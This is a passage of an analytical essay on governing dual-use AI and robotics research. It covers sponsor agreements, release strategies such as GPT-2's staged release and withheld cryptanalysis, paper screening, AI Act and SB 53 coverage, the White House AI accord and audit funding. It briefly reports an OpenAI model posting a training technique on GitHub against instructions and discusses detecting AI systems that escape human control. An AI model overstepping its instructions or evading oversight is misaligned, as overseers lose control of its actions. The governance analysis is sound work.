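| Named funder | Every paper names the body whose money it is, including any behind an intermediary | Readers learn who paid but not why |
| Limits on use | The sponsor and its contractors will not use the results to select or attack people | Strangers who download published code have promised nothing |
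| A way to withdraw | The university may leave if the purpose or the sponsor's owner changes, and the sponsor pays salaries for six more months | The sponsor keeps what it already has |

Sponsors will resist some of these terms. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept a limit on use that would defeat its reason for paying, but a laboratory can learn something from the refusal. A way to withdraw is the easiest term to forget and may matter most. A laboratory isn't really free to leave if it would have to dismiss three doctoral students.

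The people deciding can work through a short set of questions:

1. Would the group do this research if a civilian funder offered the same sum?
2. What will the sponsor get that the public won't, such as early results, working code or trained staff?
3. Which use would make the university refuse, and does the agreement rule it out?
4. Can a student or technician decline the work without losing a post?
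5. Who can say no, and has that person read the agreement?

Suppose a defence ministry offers €400,000 to the group with the camera-guided drone. In return, it wants test flights under jamming, a copy of the code and a veto over publication. The group had already planned the flights, because underground mines block satellite signals too, but the veto would give the ministry sole use of the results. The university could accept the flights, refuse the veto and ask for a ban on using the code to attack people. If the ministry dropped the veto but refused the ban, the university could ask its committee whether to support research that might be used to attack people, instead of asking a vague question about military money.

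## Deciding what to publish and release

A university that has kept the right to publish must still decide how much to release, to whom and when. Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum and warn that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. Most projects will combine several of the options below, for example by publishing a paper in full but withholding the code.

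| Option | What it prevents | What it costs science | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing directly, though outsiders may find faults sooner | Nothing | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Removing some details | Quick copying by people who can't fill the gap | Others can't fully reproduce the result | A skilled reader works out the missing part |
| Staged release | Misuse that an earlier stage would have revealed | Months of delay | Misuse stays hidden, or someone copies the work first |
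| Access for checked users | Casual and anonymous misuse | Paperwork, which is hardest on people without a known employer | An approved user leaks it |
| Reduced version | Use of the most dangerous function | Others can't test the full system | Users restore the function |
| Licence barring certain uses | Misuse by people who respect contracts | Other projects may be unable to combine the code with theirs | Armies and criminals ignore it |
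| Withholding | Copying, while the secret lasts | Nobody can check the work or build on it | Somebody else discovers the same thing |

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It then tried staged release, which means releasing a result in steps and watching for misuse between them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the largest in November.

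The delay produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small increase between the last two made the company more willing to publish the full model. Another of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but acknowledged that it could not see every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves.

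Several outsiders replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during those nine months. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but later decided not to. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about $20.

People still disagree about whether the caution was worthwhile. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AI to advance in sudden leaps. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that it was not based on any such expectation, and that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming evidence of danger before it would slow down (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

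The lack of known misuse by November 2019 can't settle this, because the strongest model had only just come out. Brundage is right that the release was a test and not just a delay. In August, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that malicious use of the large model or a partner's findings could change its plans. A laboratory that copies the method should write down in advance which findings would stop the next stage and who will look for them.

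### Holding back the details

In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that software for designing medicines could also design poisons. In under six hours, their model generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of most of them is only predicted.

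The researchers published the warning but removed problematic details, which Righetti and Boulanin give as an example of careful curation. This kept the new molecules out of circulation. A competent chemist could still grasp the idea from the title, but regulators and other laboratories needed to know it.

Removing details can make a paper too vague to be useful science. Microsoft researchers had this problem with a study of whether AI-designed proteins could evade the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected their first submission because nobody could have reproduced the work from it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating the work.

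The solution was to let a third party hold the sensitive material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered system, run with the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS, in which researchers apply for access to the data and methods. According to The Tech, *Science* had never used such a system before. The system answers the main scientific objection to the 2022 approach, because a qualified sceptic can still check the result.

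Such a system needs someone to judge applications for as long as the material is dangerous, and Horvitz endowed a nonprofit group to do it. A robotics laboratory with two doctoral students can't do that, so it would need a shared service. Biology is already moving in this direction. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January proposal to base access conditions for biological AI tools on each tool's risk.

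### Two cryptography decisions in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would resist quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

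The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that making it secure again would leave it too inefficient to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, though they had known about the attack since June, as Qtonic Quantum (2026) points out.

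The second decision involved far more secrecy. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

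The most important difference is that nobody was relying on HAWK, so publishing the attack gave criminals nothing to break into. But details of the December weaknesses could help people attack systems in daily use.

The available fixes also differed. HAWK's designers could simply withdraw it. Replacements exist for the cryptography affected in December, but organisations need time to install them. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to spend several years on their own switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Their statement gives no date or conditions for publication. They ought to provide one or the other, because the case for secrecy will weaken as others switch too.

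Outsiders could check the HAWK claim easily because Anthropic released a full paper (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) and code that runs the attack. Qtonic Quantum reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public posting. Having code to run made a large difference. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, that required too much computation to run in full. Two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

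Outsiders have only indirect evidence for the December claim. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, and the government took the findings seriously enough to issue warnings. Ivezic (2026), a consultant, proposes a better test in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*: demonstrate an attack without explaining it, for example by forging a signature for a key that somebody else chose. This may be impossible if the attack still takes too much computing power to run. The companies could instead break a smaller version of the algorithm, but this would reveal which algorithm it was.

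That part of the secret was already leaking. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* reports that the engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the government's 2 December warning that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most secure web connections, were probably much weaker than previously thought. A source named the two affected curves to NBC News and said that RSA, another common method, was not affected. But the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

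Naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, but here they could soon guess which one was meant, while defenders got contradictory advice. A hospital administrator could not tell from that advice what to replace first. Withholding the methods is therefore much easier to justify than withholding the names.

Secrecy also leads to rumours. In late November people speculated for days about some less urgent Anthropic papers on cryptography, which the company had shown to outside experts and the government before publishing. One person who had been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes a critic who said that the weeks of secrecy had caused "unnecessary panic". thezvi replies that the critics took one harmless result as proof that nothing serious was going on, and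 were wrong.

The government may want some research stopped as well as kept secret. The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

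### How long a secret lasts

Google tried a compromise in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. They published an estimate of the resources needed but withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the machine. Instead, they offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

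*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why Google's team held the circuits back. Researchers who find a software flaw normally keep it quiet until the maker has had time to fix it, then publish. The team thought this weakness was so hard to fix that withholding the circuits was justified.

Both halves of the compromise soon had problems. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's code to produce a false proof of a better result. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Two months after the original paper, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published circuits with similar costs.

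In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulates Schrottenloher and explains why the secrecy failed. Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, had already published the key technique in a paper on another subject. The announcement also drew attention to the problem and revealed that it had a solution. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

Ivezic agrees but expects governments and company lawyers to draw the opposite lesson, that a secret lasts longer if nobody knows it exists. Two past cases lend some support to that view. In 1973 the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised the encryption method now called RSA and kept it classified until 1997, though academics reinvented it in the meantime. IBM discovered a powerful code-breaking method in 1974 and kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request until outsiders found it in the late 1980s.

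These are only the secrets that came out, so we can't tell from them how long a typical secret lasts. They also date from a time when rediscovery took years of human work. Mythos took 60 hours on HAWK, and Leiden University says a human reached similar results later that week. A laboratory that withholds a result should plan for somebody else to find it within months, and use that time to help people protect themselves.

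### Screening papers and gating code

Publication rules in robotics do little to catch dangerous work. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and health, screen submissions for material that could threaten biosecurity or health. Righetti and Boulanin point out that arXiv, where most AI and robotics preprints appear, does not screen for dual-use risks, and that nothing encourages roboticists to assess those risks before putting code on GitHub.

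NeurIPS, an AI conference, has asked authors since 2020 to disclose their funding and competing interests, and in 2021 it replaced its broader impact statements with a checklist. But many authors post a preprint before review, so a conference that rejects a paper on ethical grounds can't undo its release. Reviewers also have reason to ask for more detail, as *Science* did with Microsoft's researchers.

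A conference could show whether its rules have any effect by publishing three numbers each year: how many papers reviewers flagged for possible misuse, how many authors then changed something, and how many papers it rejected for that reason. A count of completed checklists shows only that authors filled in the form. The conference could publish the same three numbers for missing funding statements.

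Righetti and Boulanin propose screening robotics papers before they appear on arXiv or at conferences. For risky code and data they suggest gated repositories, where users prove who they are through a trusted source and state what they want the material for. Companies that make synthetic genes already ask their customers for this. Professional bodies would define the risk levels:

| Risk level | What would happen |
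|---|---|
| Low | No screening or gating |
| Medium | Some screening or gating |
| High | Screening and gating, with further measures to reduce the risk |
| Unacceptable | Mainstream venues would refuse the work |

The camera-guided drone shows how hard this would be to apply. The misuse scores for its code range from 2, for thieves surveying a warehouse, to 9, for an army's attack drones. If the highest score determined access, much ordinary navigation research would be restricted. The professional bodies would have to decide whether a military use that many people support counts the same as a terrorist one.

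Gatekeeping could also favour large laboratories and states. A professor at a famous university can easily prove who they are, while a self-taught programmer in Nairobi may have no institution to vouch for them. An army denied access can pay engineers to write the code. A company might cite safety to keep useful software from its competitors. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that laboratories, companies and governments could use the process to close their research, and ask for clear rules that the whole community helps to write.

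Clear rules would help, but somebody also has to check how gatekeepers apply them. A repository could promise a decision within two weeks, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to someone outside the organisation. It could also publish its refusal rates by country and type of employer. If it refused half of the independent researchers who applied and almost no applicants from large companies, it would need to explain why.

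Righetti and Boulanin suggest that conferences could give awards for good risk assessments. This would be less burdensome and avoid most of these problems. Awards would give careful groups recognition for the work, though they wouldn't stop careless ones.

### The robot makers' pledge

Six robotics organisations, including Boston Dynamics, Unitree and Open Robotics, have signed an open letter against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. They promised not to do so themselves and called for regulation. Boston Dynamics also bans its customers from putting weapons on its robots.

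Righetti and Boulanin suggest that universities and individual researchers adopt similar terms, for example through special open-source licences. Anyone who broke the terms could lose access or software updates, or be sued. These penalties give a manufacturer some power over a customer whose robot needs spare parts and repairs, but they give a laboratory almost none over a stranger who has already downloaded its code. Such licences also conflict with the usual definition of open source, which does not allow limits on what the software is used for. Righetti and Boulanin concede that these voluntary limits may not be legally strong enough to hold violators to account.

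The pledge has not kept the signatories' technology away from armies, as the US Army's use of ROS shows. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. That doesn't prove Unitree broke its promise, because an army can buy a robot through a dealer and add the rifle itself. A buyer or a journalist could learn more by asking each signatory whether it has refused a sale or cut off a customer for fitting a weapon.

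## Having outsiders check the work

The people who assess a project's risks usually gain if it goes ahead, but they also know the work best, so an outsider can't simply replace them. Still, risk assessments that nobody else checks tend to be thin. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, asked its suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they followed the department's principles for responsible AI. A review the next year found that contractors tended to omit sensitive information, or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor" (quoted in Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice).

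Aviation has had the same problem. The US regulator let Boeing oversee some of its own inspections for years, and experts believe this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Several kinds of outsider can examine an AI project before deployment, but few of them can stop it:

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing directly, but they can refuse to write a favourable report |
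| US government testers | Models that companies volunteer, up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| California's regulators | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No release, but the state can seek penalties afterwards |
| Legislators | Budgets, testimony and some classified briefings | Public spending, and anything they can pass a law against |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | Nothing directly, but they can alert someone with more power |

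### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024. For the most powerful models, it includes binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* notes. But Article 2 of the Act excludes a great deal of dual-use research:

- AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes
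- systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service only for scientific research
- research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions

The camera-guided drone would be exempt while it flew its indoor course. The development exemption would no longer cover it during a trial in a working mine, because that is real-world testing. If the team then sold the drone to both mining companies and armies, the Act would still apply, because the drone's purpose would not be exclusively military. The Act would not apply to a version made only for armies.

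There are good reasons for these exclusions. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and few universities could manage product-safety paperwork for every experiment. But a project that is military from the start never comes under the Act.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, so the current text is the place to check when those rules apply.

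California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish information about their safety measures, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

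Some of those extra duties under the statute concern a large developer's own use of its models. The developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's model that posted a training technique on GitHub against instructions caused no harm close to that scale.

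The computing threshold also excludes almost every university. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the 64-chip training run from the energy calculation would total about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly a 1,500th of the threshold. A doctoral student who reported a danger in such a project would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law also doesn't require outside audits. An earlier bill did, but the governor vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks audits could return under the next governor. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November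 the state recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

Washington may override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains enforceable unless a court or Congress decides otherwise. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. But Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's ability to require audits could depend on which version passes.

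### Government tests and the White House accord

Federal checks on AI companies are voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the final order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Even a 90-day testing period could miss much of a model's use inside the company.

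Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants the government to be able to block releases that threaten national security. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that an administration could use security as a pretext to hold back a model for political reasons. He adds that an opaque review would make this easier. Both concerns are reasonable. A power to block releases would be safer if the government had to publish its criteria in advance and a company could appeal to a court.

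On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). They promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

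The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord |

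The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The board committees could also meet before they have an audit to read, because the auditors have no deadline.

What the auditors examine also matters. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a company promises that staff will review every alert from its monitoring software within a day. An auditor could confirm that they do, even if the software misses most of the dangerous behaviour. The White House statement, reported by Reuters in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes a broader job, to "monitor model safety". The contracts will show which job the auditors have.

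The accord does not name the auditors, set a testing method or guarantee access to unreleased models. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm objects that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from being undercut by careless ones. Both articles come from the auditing business, which would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the gaps they describe are real.

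The government has a conflict of interest too, because the Pentagon wants the companies' models to be safe but also wants them soon. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as one of the leaders of the task force that deals with the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their models.

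In January, a customer, journalist or board member could ask each company who its auditor is, what other work the auditor does for the company, which models the auditor may test, whether it can see internal deployments, and whether it can publish without permission.

### Who pays the checkers

An auditor who depends on one client has reason to please it. The international ethics code for accountants limits this dependence. If a listed company provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm needs additional safeguards, and after five such years it must normally give up the client. An AI evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six signatories would get about 17 per cent from each, which is above that threshold.

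Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, want to avoid company money altogether. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They conclude that sustained funding from outside the industry would help independent monitoring more than any other structural change, and that philanthropists could start providing it now. They worked through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and groups like theirs would be natural candidates for such grants.

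An evaluator that replaced a company's money with a single foundation's would still depend on one funder. A donor may own shares in an AI developer, or may expect alarming findings and lose interest in an evaluator who keeps finding nothing. A cap on the share of income from any one funder, like the accountants' 15 per cent, would help in either case. Free use of models, which OpenAI gave METR's investigators, should count towards the cap. New evaluators may need a few years to comply, because they often begin with one grant.

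But independent funding doesn't give outsiders access to the evidence. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of evidence that monitors could look for, including unexpected network traffic and conversations that users post online. Many of the most revealing records, such as a company's internal logs, are private. Public evidence also tends to appear only after deployment, and a model that runs entirely on a laboratory's own machines leaves far less of it.

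### A proposal for binding vetoes

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that risk assessments achieve little while nobody has the authority to act on them. They propose committees that could stop military or abusive uses of AI research at several stages:

| Stage | Who prepares the case | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a military grant | The grants or technology-transfer office, within 10 days | A university veto committee, within 30 days |
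| Approving a partnership | No set procedure | A university committee |
| Publishing | The authors, who state risks and conditions of use | Unclear |
| Licensing the results | The technology-transfer office, within 10 days | The veto committee, which must approve the limits on use |
| Deploying the results | The organisation deploying them | The veto committee, within 30 days |

Sahoo and colleagues contradict themselves on publication. They say a veto should cover transfer and deployment but never research or publication. Yet their model grant condition requires committee review before publication, and they describe past face-recognition papers as missed chances for a veto. They should drop the publication veto, which would be the easiest to abuse as censorship.

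Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to hold the veto directly. The committee in their example has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. The two community representatives therefore cannot veto anything without the support of three other members.

The proposal includes several protections against abuse. The committee could act only on risks defined in advance. It would publish its reasons and reconsider each veto every year. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, and rules would protect committee members and objectors from retaliation.

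But the trigger they suggest for autonomous systems is too easy to avoid. It requires a direct application to weapons that lack meaningful human control. It also requires military funding, an approach to the researcher by a defence body, or a publication that discusses weapons. A privately funded team that no defence body had approached could escape review by not mentioning weapons in its paper. The camera-guided drone would probably escape too, because navigation software has many uses and doesn't choose targets.

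Sahoo and colleagues propose that funders cut off future grants to a university that ignores a veto. Licences would let the university inspect how a company uses the results, end the agreement and claim damages. These penalties could deter a university or a licensee, but a military funder has little reason to require a committee that could veto its own projects.

The deadline creates another way around the committee, because a project goes ahead if the committee reaches no decision within 30 days. This rule stops members from blocking a project by delaying, but an administrator who wants the grant could make it hard for the committee to meet before the deadline. Passing undecided cases to the appeals board would be fairer to both sides.

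Sahoo and colleagues cite medical ethics boards, export controls and nuclear inspections as precedents. The medical boards are the best evidence that a university committee can hold a binding veto, since US institutions without a working board can lose federal research money. But those boards have no power over what others later do with the findings. Nuclear inspection is hard to apply to software because inspectors can't count copies of a program as they count uranium.

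The paper's mathematical model adds no evidence that vetoes work, because it simply assumes that a veto makes 100 per cent of responsibility enforceable. Without a veto, the model assumes that responsibility is split equally among *n* bodies and that each additional body cooperates with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*, or about 13 per cent with the paper's values of six bodies and α = 0.95.

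Even so, a civilian funder could try giving the committee a veto at the grant stage, when projects are easiest to refuse. After a year it could publish how many projects the committee stopped, how many it changed and how many went through because time ran out. Bavarian universities would need legal advice first, because the state bans civil clauses.

### Secrecy at the Pentagon

Outsiders have the least access to military AI. Toh and Ayoub studied the Pentagon's programmes through public records and interviews. The armed forces keep their inventories of AI systems secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Under a 2024 presidential memorandum, agencies must list their high-impact uses of AI, but they need not show the list to Congress. They can also waive the memorandum's safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers without limit.

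Toh and Ayoub call military AI a "triple black box". Even the developers may not understand why a system gave a particular answer, national security rules hide how the military uses it, and the supplier can treat its design as a trade secret.

Procurement records help less than they should. Spending through "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract popular for AI prototypes, rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half of these agreements go to groups of companies, and the records don't always list every member or each member's share of the money, which is another case of the pass-through problem. The Pentagon also removed some surveillance and intelligence contracts from public databases between 2024 and 2025.

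The Pentagon has weakened its internal checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of 268 major weapons systems. Scale AI, which sells language-model services to the military, is helping to develop the framework for testing such models. Congress also gets less advice than it once did because it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that used the term "dual-use" in the 1990s.

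There is a serious case for some secrecy. Toh and Ayoub accept that information about intelligence sources and methods may be too sensitive to publish, and test results can be sensitive too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that target-recognition software from Project Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. An enemy could use the snow figure to decide when to move its tanks. But without such figures, Congress might pay for software that performs worse than the soldiers it is meant to help.

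The secrecy also limits Toh and Ayoub's own conclusions. They document weak rules and several failed systems, but outsiders can't calculate what share of the Pentagon's AI has been properly tested. They recommend unclassified summaries of how the military uses AI systems, whether it has tested them adequately and what part contractors play. Cleared members of Congress could see the full results. The public might then learn, for example, that a system met seven of its ten requirements in independent tests in 2026, but not which three it failed.
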